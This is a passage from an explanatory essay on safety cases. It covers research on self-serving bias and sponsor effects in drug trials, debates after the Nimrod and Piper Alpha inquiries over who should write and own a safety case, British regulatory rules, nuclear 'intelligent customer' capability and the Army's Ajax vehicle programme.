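People who are assigned a side tend to judge the facts in that side's favour, even when they would gain by judging accurately. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned half to be plaintiffs, suing for $100,000, and half to be defendants. A judge who had read the same material had awarded $30,560. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and was offered a reward for a close guess. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants'.

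In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their experiments, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. The consultant treated the six leaks in a similar way, examining a welcome exclusion less critically than an unwelcome correction. Training doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research found that lawyers and law students are also, on average, prone to self-serving judgements when they represent a client.

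In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) used a task closer to consultancy. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and could earn a bonus for coming within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

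The agents presumably believed their private figures, since they could only lose money by slanting them. They also underestimated how much their role had affected those figures. The sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but the gap between the groups was nearly $8 million.

The experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some got a fixed $9, some shared in the client's result, and some hoped for future business that the client could award at its discretion. These schemes made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, and even agents on the fixed fee were biased. This suggests that changing payment terms may not achieve much, but it is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions. Pay did seem to affect the advice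 agents gave openly. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, but two-thirds of the revisions suggested by the group hoping for future business moved the figure further in the client's favour.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five deliberately difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The difference is modest, but the instruction was weak, since the cases were hypothetical, no fee depended on the answer, and the auditors had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

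### Who paid for the drug trial

Medical Xpress (2017) reports that in drug trials, where a great deal of money is involved, a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose which results to report, and describe them in the conclusions. These choices are similar to those listed for the fuel pipe.

The largest summary of the evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for which Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the results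 and low quality for the conclusions. Conclusions also agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on two standard checks for bias, randomisation and follow-up, and better on a third, blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. A reviewer using a checklist of methods would have passed them. A reviewer could likewise pass a biased safety case if it follows every rule on format and procedure.

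*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other under different sponsors. This addresses the objection to figures like these that companies may pay for trials of drugs that really are better. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

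Most of this effect arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen favourable designs, at least in the features she could observe, such as dosage and trial length. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Selective publication is the same practice as reporting one pass out of five tries, repeated across an industry, and a public record of the tries seems to reduce it.

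Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments, found that they reported smaller ones. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, that difference could be chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies can be more favourable than their results.

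### What carries over to safety cases

No one seems to have measured how much more often a paid safety case author finds a system safe than an unpaid one would, and the figure of 1.27 from medicine can't be used instead. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) note in *Safety Cases* that proponents of safety cases have relied on theory and on "plausible, common-sense arguments".

The effect of pay on safety cases would be hard to measure directly. Oostrom could compare trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors, but an aircraft usually has one safety case, and nobody commissions a second from an author with no stake. Accidents are also too rare to show which conclusions were wrong. The effect could be larger or smaller than in drug trials. A drug company can leave a whole trial unpublished, while a buyer may have the right to see a contractor's failed tests, which should make selective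 reporting harder. But safety cases may leave more room for bias, because many entries in a hazard log rest on one engineer's estimate of something that has never happened, whereas a trial counts patients who got better.

The direction of the effect is a safer inference. The experiments involved ambiguous evidence, a person with a side, and a judgement that nobody could easily check, and writing a safety case often involves all three. The evidence on deadlines is much weaker, because none of these experiments varied the time people had. It is a reasonable guess that a deadline leads authors to skip the tilting rig or the meeting with the mechanics. A trial with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better field evidence on the effect of who chooses and pays the checker, but the auditors were measuring pollution, which is more clear-cut than arguing that an aircraft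 is safe.

### Slant and concealment

An author who comes to believe that a leak is unlikely after explaining away four leaks has written a slanted safety case, while one who knows that the shroud failed at 30 degrees and leaves it out has concealed evidence. Readers may be unable to tell the two reports apart, but the problems need different remedies.

Penalties work better against concealment than against sincere belief in a biased rating, because only an author who knows they are hiding something can weigh the risk of getting caught. Moore and colleagues argue that laws against fraud assume people are aware of their bias, and that a distant and uncertain punishment has less influence than a client in the same room. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call such unwitting compromise "moral seduction" in an earlier article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006).

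Disclosing the interest is a weak remedy for slant. Readers who see on the cover that the manufacturer paid for the safety case know to discount it, but not by how much or on which pages. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* reports research showing that disclosure is often ineffective, because people struggle to disregard bad advice once they have heard it, and that it can even make matters worse. Disclosing the tests is more useful. If the consultant has to list every run and the list is complete, readers can base their calculation on one pass out of five, whether the consultant left the four failures out of the safety case through wishful thinking or fraud.

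Warning authors about bias doesn't seem to help. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had found that people who learned about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune. In the lawsuit experiment, they instead asked the students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others.

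A buyer could ask the consultant to do the same for the fuel pipe, writing down the best reasons for thinking it dangerous before rating the risk. Nobody has shown that this works on safety engineers, but it would take perhaps a day. It would do little about an author who knows the weaknesses and has decided to leave them out. To catch such omissions, the buyer needs the hazard log and test records, and someone who can understand them.

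## Choosing who writes the safety case

The buyer's choice of author affects how likely a safety case is to be slanted or to conceal information. People who know a system well enough to write its safety case nearly always have a stake in its conclusion, while people without a stake mostly have to learn the system from documents. The buyer therefore has to decide which knowledge the case needs most and which conflicts of interest someone else can keep in check.

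### Five possible authors

The manufacturer of the survey aircraft knows why the fuel pipe runs above the hot duct. It has the drawings and the test rig, and it can work out what moving the pipe would cost. It also has the most to lose if the pipe is in the wrong place. A manufacturer's safety case typically fails because it describes the aircraft as designed rather than as it flies now. A manufacturer can also lose its knowledge of the design over time. By the time BAE Systems assessed the Nimrod, it had to rely on old records.

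An operator knows that a coupling drips after a cold night, that its crews fly steep turns all day, and that its hangar puts off seal changes in the busy season. It can also act on a finding the next morning. But it wants to keep the aircraft flying, and it typically fails by no longer noticing familiar problems. Haddon-Cave called this "normalization of deviance" in the case of the Nimrod's fuel leaks. An operator may also lack design data, so a mechanic who can count drips may not know how hot a duct gets if a valve sticks.

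An outside consultant knows the methods, such as how to run a hazard meeting or work out which failures have to combine to cause a fire. The consultant has an interest in the fee and the next contract, and typically fails by not knowing the aircraft well enough. Haddon-Cave complained that ministry project teams routinely gave safety cases to consultants who had little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the aircraft and might never have seen one of the type. The consultants themselves called the paperwork "bumpf", and some cases followed such a mechanical format that secretaries at the consultancies had prepared them. He gives no count, so his complaints are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, and they don't apply to a consultant who spends a month in the hangar.

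A regulator sees many operators' safety cases and earns nothing by approving any of them. But it knows less about this aircraft than the people who built it or fly it. It also has a stake, because the public will blame it for a fire but seldom for a grounded aircraft, and this could make it too cautious. The worse problem is that once the regulator has written the case, it has a reason to defend it, and the operator may start to think of safety as the regulator's job.

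The manufacturer and the operator can also each write part of the safety case. Each then covers what it knows best, but such a case typically fails where one part depends on the other. Suppose the manufacturer rates the fire risk as acceptable because mechanics will change the seals every four years, and the operator leaves them in for five because the manufacturer has fitted a shroud. Neither has assessed the aircraft as it is flown, with old seals and a shroud that drains badly in a turn. The Military Aviation Authority notes in its manual that the control of a design hazard may depend heavily on procedures and training, that protection against human error may depend on the design, and that people often miss these links.

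### What Cullen heard about consultants

People who argue that operators should write their own safety cases usually start from Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha fire. The Military Aviation Authority's manual quotes Cullen as saying that safety has to be organised by those "directly affected by the implications of failure". He also wanted the safety case to be part of a continuing dialogue between the operator and the regulator, which an operator would struggle to maintain if someone else wrote the document and kept it.

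About ten years later, Cullen led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which two trains collided outside Paddington and 31 people died. Train companies already had to have safety cases, which the owner of the track accepted. Haddon-Cave recounts that a Mr Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Speaking from personal experience, Brown said the process would not work unless people did it in-house and involved all parties.

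Brown had probably read more railway safety cases than most witnesses, and he did not sell them. But the quoted evidence is one inspector's experience, and it doesn't include how many consultant-written cases he had seen or what happened to the companies that used them. It also doesn't separate the effect of writing the case in-house from the effect of involving the workforce. Head office staff could write a company's case without ever speaking to a driver, and Brown would presumably have expected that to fail too. He thought managers failed to get the message through to all levels because they did not involve everybody or write documents that people could understand and use.

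Entec, a consultancy, also suggested in a report commissioned by Cullen that employees who helped to produce the safety case would have "ownership" of it, which could strengthen their commitment to its arguments. Other senior executives told Cullen they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' input was. Their accounts are more persuasive than a general belief in consultation because they had expected less. But none of this evidence compares companies that wrote their own safety cases with similar companies that bought them, and Haddon-Cave's agreement is not fully independent support because Cullen assisted his inquiry.

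### Why the duty holder should write it

The case for authorship by the duty holder rests on three premises:

1. The duty holder controls the risk.
2. Writing the safety case produces an understanding of the risk.
3. People act on what they own.

Control is the easiest reason to defend for having the operator write the safety case. If a test shows that the shroud drains badly in a turn, the manufacturer can warn the operator, but only the operator can ban steep turns that afternoon. The operator also decides who flies, in what weather, and whether to ground an aircraft when a seal change is late. Its control is incomplete because it can't change the design by moving the pipe. Some manufacturers also keep considerable control after the sale. For example, a software company that can update its product overnight in every hospital that uses it can change the risk before the staff arrive for work.

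The claim about understanding is plausible because someone who has to finish the sentence "the risk of fire is acceptable because" soon finds out whether they know the reason. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists a related benefit, which is that people who operate and maintain a system can point out weaknesses in the safety argument when they see how their work supports it. A mechanic who knows that the fire rating depends on changing the seal every four years is less likely to delay the change to five years. But this benefit comes from doing the analysis. The secretaries in Haddon-Cave's example wrote the pages but presumably learned little about aircraft, and an operator that fills in a template itself will not learn much more.

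Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. This is often used as an example of how people act on what they own, but it shows only that people can't act on a document they have never heard of, which the ministry could have fixed by sending them a copy. The belief that people are more likely to act on a safety case if they wrote it than if they only know about it depends on evidence like Entec's, which is a reasonable prediction about human nature.

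Commitment to an argument can also do harm. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents came to believe figures that suited their side. An operator that has spent a year arguing that its aircraft is safe may likewise be slow to accept that it isn't. If writing the safety case does make the duty holder more committed to it, an outsider needs to check the argument before everyone becomes attached to it.

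### Haddon-Cave's five recommendations

In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave went further than Cullen's witnesses and asked the ministry to stop industry from writing military safety cases at all. Recommendations 22.1 to 22.5 include six principles with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" concerns authorship: under Recommendations 22.3 and 22.4, the case should come from inside the services, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role in it.

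*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the External Audit Panel of the new Military Aviation Authority (MAA), compares each recommendation with the Defence Secretary's 2009 response and the position by 2012.

| Recommendation | What Haddon-Cave asked for | What the ministry did |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | Keep safety cases if the ministry brings them in-house and slims them down, with one concise case for each aircraft type, owned by the regulator | Agreed in principle, but gave ownership in service to the duty holders |
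| 22.2 | Call them "Risk Cases", because they are about managing risk and not assuming safety | Refused, because a new name would add confusion |
| 22.3 | Have the regulator or the armed services write and maintain them, and take back those that industry was running | Agreed in principle, but continued to rely on industry for the initial design safety case |
| 22.4 | Give front-line maintainers and operators a major role | Agreed; by 2012 the auditors found them increasingly involved, though this was still developing |
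| 22.5 | Rewrite the ministry's procedures to fit the six principles | Gave this priority in the rewrite of its regulations, and had issued the basic principles by 2012 |

A presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014) counts 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations as accepted. This total is misleading on the question of who writes the safety case. It includes 18 recommendations that the ministry accepted only in principle, among them 22.1 and 22.3, and the ministry changed the central point of both. The regulator did not become the owner of the safety case, and manufacturers continued to write the design part.

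### Objections

In 2009 the ministry decided to take charge of compiling safety cases, but to base them on design evidence from the manufacturer together with occurrence reports, fault data from aircraft in service and information on human factors. Manufacturers can argue that only the designer knows the design, but this division is still sensible. The designer has to contribute, but much of the other evidence comes from the people who use the aircraft, and the designer doesn't need to decide what all the evidence shows.

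The objection is strongest for a new kind of system, which nobody has experience of using. *RA 1205*, the Military Aviation Authority's regulation on aircraft safety cases, tells the buyer in that situation to assemble a group of suitably qualified people to stand in for the missing users. They will do worse than real users, but they may still ask questions about use, such as how steeply the aircraft turns.

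Small operators have a different difficulty. A charter firm with two survey aircraft and one engineer cannot spare anyone for six months to write a safety case, and it may never need to write another. If it hands the whole job to a consultant, it gets the kind of case that Brown thought useless. It can instead have the consultant run the hazard meeting, do the calculations and draft the text, while its own engineer and pilots supply the facts and make the decisions. This takes several days of their time, which is a lot for a firm that small. Several operators of the same aircraft can share some of the work, because much of the argument and evidence will be the same. Each still has to add its own conditions of use, since a firm that flies surveys over the desert can't copy the limits from one that works in Scotland.

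Operators also want their equipment in service, which weakens the argument for relying on people "directly affected by the implications of failure". A managing director who needs an aircraft back before the summer does not share the pilots' risk of being on board during a fuel fire. Sir Clive Loader, who headed the RAF's Air Command, similarly wanted air and ground crews involved in any review of the Nimrod's safety case, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the "greatest personal interest" in its safety.

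Involving crews therefore adds facts and partly offsets the operator's conflict of interest. But crews also want to fly, and they can grow used to a leak, so somebody outside the operator still has to be able to refuse the case.

Recommendation 22.3 lets either the regulator or the services write the safety case, and 22.1 makes the regulator its owner. If the regulator writes or owns the case, no one is left to judge it. The Military Aviation Authority says it is separate from the rest of the ministry for this reason. It argues that because the ministry both creates and regulates the risk, the same part of the ministry should not prepare a safety argument and then declare it acceptable.

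Haddon-Cave seems to have noticed part of the problem. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, he recommended that any accident inquiry examining the regulator's own decisions should report to a senior civil servant above the regulator. That would help after a crash, but it would do nothing about a bad safety case before one. A charitable reading of 22.1 is that he wanted to take the safety cases for the Nimrod's successors away from project teams like the one that had ordered, received and signed off the Nimrod's. Giving the case to the operator also achieves that, and it leaves the regulator free to reject the case.

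### Owning a case without writing every page

The first three of these objections are much weaker once authorship and ownership are separate. The premises about control, understanding and commitment support the view that the duty holder should do the main thinking and make the decisions, but they don't require it to draft, for example, an analysis of duct temperatures.

For the survey aircraft, the work might divide like this:

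- The manufacturer writes up the duct temperatures, the shroud tests and the cost of moving the pipe.
- The mechanics provide the record of leaks and say how often they really change the seals.
- The pilots describe how steeply they turn and whether they would smell fuel in time.
- A consultant runs the hazard meeting, combines the failure rates and drafts the report.
- The operator's head of flying sets the conditions of use, decides whether to ban steep turns until someone has tested the shroud at an angle, and writes the summary.

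The last task should stay with the operator even if the consultant is the better writer. If the head of flying can't explain on one page why the fire risk is acceptable, the operator doesn't yet own the case in any useful sense, regardless of the contract.

The Military Aviation Authority treats ownership of a safety case as a set of duties for a named person. The operating duty holder must formally review the case at least once a year, and again when a new person takes over the post. The duty holder must also sign a personal statement that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable in the stated conditions, and list any areas of concern. Outside organisations that supply parts of the case are responsible for those parts and must tell the owner about any deficiency, but the owner must make sure these organisations know what depends on their work.

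Assigning these duties to the right person on paper doesn't guarantee that the work will move to them. The ministry announced in 2009 that duty holders would own safety cases in service. Three years later, the auditors suggested that the ministry might need to be clearer about who owned a case at the design stage and in operation. Ten years after the Review, and after a rewrite of the regulations, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) acknowledged that safety cases could often still focus on the equipment and be led by the procurement team. That team had the contracts, the documents and the contact with the manufacturer, which probably mattered more in daily work than a rule about ownership.

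### Who has to write it under British rules

British safety case rules mostly put the duty on whoever controls the use of the system. They differ in what they require of the maker and in who judges the safety case.

Under the offshore Safety Case Regulations of 2015, the operator of a production platform, or the company that controls the operation of a mobile drilling rig, must prepare the safety case. It must consult the workforce's safety representatives, and it can't start work until the regulator accepts the case. It must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years. This is close to what Cullen wanted after Piper Alpha. The company may hire consultants to help, but it can't transfer the duty to them.

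A nuclear site licence puts a similar duty on the licensee, the company that runs the site. Under the licence's Condition 14, the licensee must have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold its permission for important steps. However, the designer of a new type of reactor often submits a generic safety case for the design before anyone has chosen a site. The future licensee then has to turn it into a case for a particular reactor, with its own staff, cooling water and neighbours.

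Under Issue 8 of *RA 1205*, the senior official responsible for a military aircraft programme owns the safety case from the concept stage. The operating duty holder takes it over before anyone faces a risk from flying the aircraft in service. A safety case may have only one owner at a time, but if two organisations fly the same type for different purposes, each needs its own case. Whoever is responsible for test flights must own a separate case for them, because a test crew relies more on its own skill and on tight control of each flight than on a finished assessment of the aircraft. If a contractor flies military-registered aircraft, its accountable manager has the same duty to own a safety case as an RAF commander.

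The Military Aviation Authority reviews a report of the case before it activates the aircraft on the military register, and the programme must get independent assurance before the aircraft enters service. After that, the duty holder does most of the annual assurance itself. This keeps the operator involved, but an operator that has grown used to a leak may be checking its own judgement.

Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the person responsible for a building's safety case may have had nothing to do with its design. In England, a residential building counts as higher-risk if it has at least two homes and is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Once it is occupied, its "principal accountable person", usually the owner or the body responsible for repairing its structure and exterior, must assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure and prepare a safety case report for the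 Building Safety Regulator. For new buildings, the law requires the developer to hand over a digital record of the design and construction. The architect of an older building may have died and the builder may have gone out of business decades ago, so the landlord of a tower from 1968 may have to pay a surveyor to open up a wall to find out how it was built.

The landlord is in the opposite position to the manufacturer in the aircraft example. It has control and legal responsibility but little design knowledge, so the law makes it responsible for obtaining that knowledge. The landlord does not have to do the structural engineering itself, but if it files a surveyor's report without reading it, it repeats the Nimrod project team's error.

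NHS software has two safety cases. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys it. Under the 2018 editions, the manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report, and appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. A hospital that builds its own software has to meet both standards.

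Suppose a prescribing program lists two drugs with similar names next to each other, and a tired doctor clicks on the wrong one. The manufacturer can separate the names or add a warning, and its safety case must address the risk in the product. The hospital knows that its doctors already dismiss forty warnings a shift, and only the hospital can decide which of those to turn off. If the manufacturer lists "user training" as the control in its hazard log, the hospital has to provide that training or find another control. Having two safety cases leaves the same gap as with the seals and the shroud, unless someone at the hospital reads the manufacturer's log and follows up every control that depends on hospital staff. Neither standard requires a regulator to accept the case before use, so safety depends heavily on that person's review.

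### Matching the author to the system

None of these five sets of rules makes the regulator the author, and all of them allow outside help. Within these rules, the choice of author depends mostly on who knows the design and who controls how people use the system.

| Who holds the design knowledge | Who controls use | Author | Owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | An operator with its own engineers | The operator leads, and the manufacturer writes the design part | The operator | A military aircraft in service |
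| The manufacturer | A small operator | The operator's staff and a consultant together, using the manufacturer's evidence | The operator | A charter firm's survey aircraft |
| Designers who are still at work | Nobody yet | The buyer's programme team, with future users or qualified stand-ins | The head of the programme, until handover | A new type of aircraft |
| Nobody in full, because only records remain | An operator or landlord | The operator or landlord leads, with engineers who inspect the system as it is now | The operator or landlord | An old tower block |
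| The manufacturer | Many users in different settings | The manufacturer for the product, and each user for its own setting | Each for its own case; the user also checks that the two fit together | Hospital software |
| One organisation that designs and runs the system | The same organisation | The staff who run it, together with the designers | A senior person on the operating side, with an outside body to accept or refuse the case | An AI developer's own model |

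## Keeping enough expertise to judge a bought safety case

The owner of the survey aircraft has to decide whether to believe its safety case, whoever drafts it. An owner that can judge work it has paid for is called an intelligent customer. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, defines this capability as an organisation's ability to understand where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and review and accept the result.

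If contractors prepare a nuclear site's safety case, the licensee must be able to check their qualifications, method, data and assumptions. It has to understand the limits of the analysis and challenge it, and its own staff should be able to lead in presenting the argument to the regulator. They don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves.

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the licensee is responsible for safety and can't pass that duty to a contractor, so it has to understand work that it didn't do. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar requirement, under the name "informed customer", in a 2016 safety standard. Western Europe's nuclear regulators also expect operators to keep enough competent staff in-house to specify and evaluate contractors' safety work.

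ONR also says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005, the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, and events during the construction of new reactors in France and Finland. It gives no details, so the list helps explain why ONR worries about outsourcing but offers little evidence of how much a more expert customer would have helped.

### Contract managers and design authorities

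A contract manager checks that the safety case arrived on 31 March, covers every required heading and cost what the consultant quoted. The slanted case for the survey aircraft would pass all three checks. An intelligent customer would ask why the consultant tested the shroud only on a level rig. ONR also distinguishes "intelligent customer" from "intelligent client", which people in construction and government property use mostly to mean skill in managing projects and commercial relationships.

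A nuclear licensee also has a "design authority", the part of the organisation with the knowledge and responsibility to keep the design sound throughout the plant's life. On the survey aircraft, a design authority would decide whether the safety case still holds if someone fits a cheaper seal. This role differs from that of an intelligent customer, which judges work the organisation buys and can assess an analysis of duct temperatures without having designed the duct.

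ONR treats both roles as part of a licensee's "core safety capability", the knowledge and people it must keep within its own organisation. The original designer never counts towards this, however long it stays involved. But ONR allows "embedded contractors", who train and work under the licensee's arrangements, to act as the intelligent customer. This is practical when skills are scarce, but it creates a conflict of interest if the embedded engineer's employer wrote the safety case or hopes to write the next one. A buyer should therefore check who else pays the people judging the work.

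### Building the capability

Suppose a government mapping agency buys four of the survey aircraft, and the manufacturer and a consultant write most of the safety case. The agency should start by listing the decisions it can't contract out. Outsiders can advise on all of them, but the agency has to be able to make each one itself and carry it out.

It then names a post for each decision, since otherwise the decision tends to fall to whoever is chairing the meeting. The agency's list might look like this:

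| Post | Decisions | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Head of flying | Which conditions of use the case must cover, and when to ground the aircraft | Say how steeply crews turn, and notice a test that doesn't cover it |
| Chief engineer | Whether the evidence is good enough to close a hazard | Follow the argument from a test to a rating, and recalculate a leak rate from maintenance records |
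| Safety manager | Which parts of the case need a closer look | Notice a missing hazard, and know when to call in a specialist |
| Chief executive | Whether to accept the case | Explain the main risks on one page, and refuse the case when refusal is expensive |

ONR expects licensees to appoint such people formally and to record their posts in the "nuclear baseline", which sets out the staff and skills the organisation needs to stay safe. Licensees also have to plan for absences and arrange a proper handover when someone leaves or the project enters a new phase. Board members need training too, because ONR regards the board as the "ultimate" intelligent customer.

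The Nuclear Institute's industry guide, *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), starts with the organisation's activities, then sets out which capabilities are core and which are outsourced, and only then defines posts, staff numbers and competencies. This order makes it harder for a manager to start with the headcount the budget allows and call whatever those people can do sufficient.

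These people need access to the design data. The chief engineer can't recalculate the leak rate from a summary, and needs the drawings, the maintenance records and the results of both failed and successful tests. The agency should secure this access in the contract, because the manufacturer has little reason to share the data after signing. This is harder for a company building its first nuclear power station, because the designer may hold most of the knowledge at the start. ONR expects the company to plan what knowledge it will take over and when, so that its capability grows as the designer's role shrinks.

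The last step is to ask whether the agency's staff could reject a supplier's work and explain why. ONR's inspectors test this by asking a licensee how it arrived at the specification, why the contractor suited the task, and how it decided that the finished work was good enough. The contractor's reputation would not answer the last question. The agency could also test itself by giving its chief engineer an old safety case with a known flaw. It may learn more by looking for the last document it sent back to a supplier. If there isn't one, its staff may be unable to recognize poor work, though its suppliers may also be excellent.

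### How buyers lose it

Suppose the agency employs six engineers at £90,000 a year each, and a new finance director cuts four of the posts. The saving of £360,000 appears in that year's accounts. The manufacturer still sends reports, probably with fewer arguments to delay them, and the aircraft still fly. Because fires are rare, the cut may look efficient for ten years before anyone learns that nobody has been checking the ratings properly.

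The manufacturer is also likely to want an engineer who knows both the aircraft and the customer's rules, and it can often pay more. Hiring one may well improve its safety cases, but the person best able to find faults in them now works for the company that wrote them. Like the Nimrod project team, the agency then gives the job to someone junior, who may understand the engineering but lacks the standing to delay a delivery. After a few such departures, nobody at the agency remembers what the experienced engineers used to ask, so it may not know what to look for when it next hires.

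ONR expects licensees to look for this kind of weakness before it causes trouble. Licensees have to consider how scarce a contractor's skills are, how much a replacement would need to know about the site, and what to do if the contract ended. Staff on loan from a parent company can't return unless the licensee has arranged cover.

Between 1998 and 2006, the Ministry of Defence lost much of its ability to check the safety cases it bought. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, chapter 13 of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a programme begun in 2002 to cut manpower by 20–40%, and the transfer to industry of work traditionally done by people in uniform. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and stopped doing full airworthiness audits, and its engineering skills and technical support declined. It also lost the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had been in charge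 of the 1998 review that warned of overstretch in the Nimrod force.

The ministry also removed a level of senior officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness to project teams. George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when they were gone. Ambitious officers had less reason to ask awkward questions. One former senior officer recalled that in the late 1990s officers had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

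Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the loss of XV230. His conclusion doesn't show that a larger team would have caught the fire hazard, since counting the open hazards in the contractor's reports took little specialist knowledge.

### The Army's Ajax vehicle

The British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle is a later test of whether the ministry could judge what it bought. General Dynamics received the contract to design and demonstrate the vehicle in 2010 and the production contract in 2014, according to European Security & Defence's *UK MoD publishes lessons learned from Ajax programme* (2023). The ministry ordered 589 vehicles in six versions for jobs such as reconnaissance, command and repair. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) reports that the ministry agreed an all-inclusive price that would not change with the length of the work or the supplier's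 costs.

The Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, argues in *Lessons from the Ajax Programme* that both government and industry had lost their expertise because of more than 15 years of failure to follow through on armoured vehicle projects. It warns that a government that runs down its own expertise has to rely on companies' claims about what they can deliver by a given date for a fixed sum.

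The ministry planned to have its first usable force of Ajax vehicles by July 2020, but missed both that date and a revised date of June 2021. It had expected design and manufacture to overlap by three years and four months, but the National Audit Office put the overlap at seven years and nine months. By December 2021, General Dynamics had built 324 hulls. Each hull built before the design was settled made a redesign more expensive, just as the fuel pipe became more expensive to redesign once the fleet of survey aircraft had been built.

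Army crews tested the Ajax vehicles, so the ministry wasn't relying only on the manufacturer's reports. In September 2021, the vehicles had 27 limitations on their use, 22 of them related to safety. The ministry evidently knew about many of the vehicles' faults.

The Ministry of Defence's safety director, David King, reviewed the Ajax armoured vehicle's noise and vibration problems in a report published in December 2021. According to the ministry's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, he found failings in how it had handled health and safety concerns raised during the trials, and in its acquisition system more generally. Sky News' *Army pauses use of Ajax armoured fighting vehicles* (2025), citing the 2021 review, reports that in December 2018 people first raised issues such as possible hearing damage, but the trials went on until November 2020. The Army then offered hearing tests to more than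 300 soldiers, and 17 were still under specialist care in December 2021.

An offer of a hearing test doesn't mean that a soldier was injured. But *Ajax armoured vehicle personnel suffer hearing loss*, by Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that represents Ajax personnel, reports that the ministry has since admitted fault in claims by the firm's clients.

The ministry then asked a barrister, Clive Sheldon, to examine how it shares problems and passes them upwards. His *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) made 24 recommendations, including eight on sharing and escalating information and four on relations between the ministry's procurement organisation and its defence laboratory. According to Civil Service World, he found that ministers and senior officials were surprised in late 2020 and early 2021 by how much risk the programme was running. People on the "shopfloor"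 often understood the problems better, but senior officials too easily dismissed them. The ministry relied too much on individuals brave enough to go outside their chain of command, and the focus on the 2020 target added pressure. The BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reports that Sheldon found errors of judgement but no evidence of misconduct.

These findings complicate RUSI's explanation. A shortage of expertise may well explain why the ministry believed what it did about price and dates. It does less to explain why the trials continued for another two years, because people had raised the danger to hearing in 2018. The ministry failed to get that knowledge to someone who would stop the trials. A buyer can fail in the same way even with a competent engineer in every post in the mapping agency's table.

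### Ajax since November 2025

The ministry declared the first Ajax force ready on 5 November 2025, after the responsible minister, Luke Pollard, had asked for assurances. Pollard (2025), in *Wednesday 26th November 2025*, told Parliament that senior ministry personnel had assured him in writing that the system was safe. LBC reported that month that the ministry was also telling the press that a safety team had investigated complaints from the summer and found "no systemic issues".

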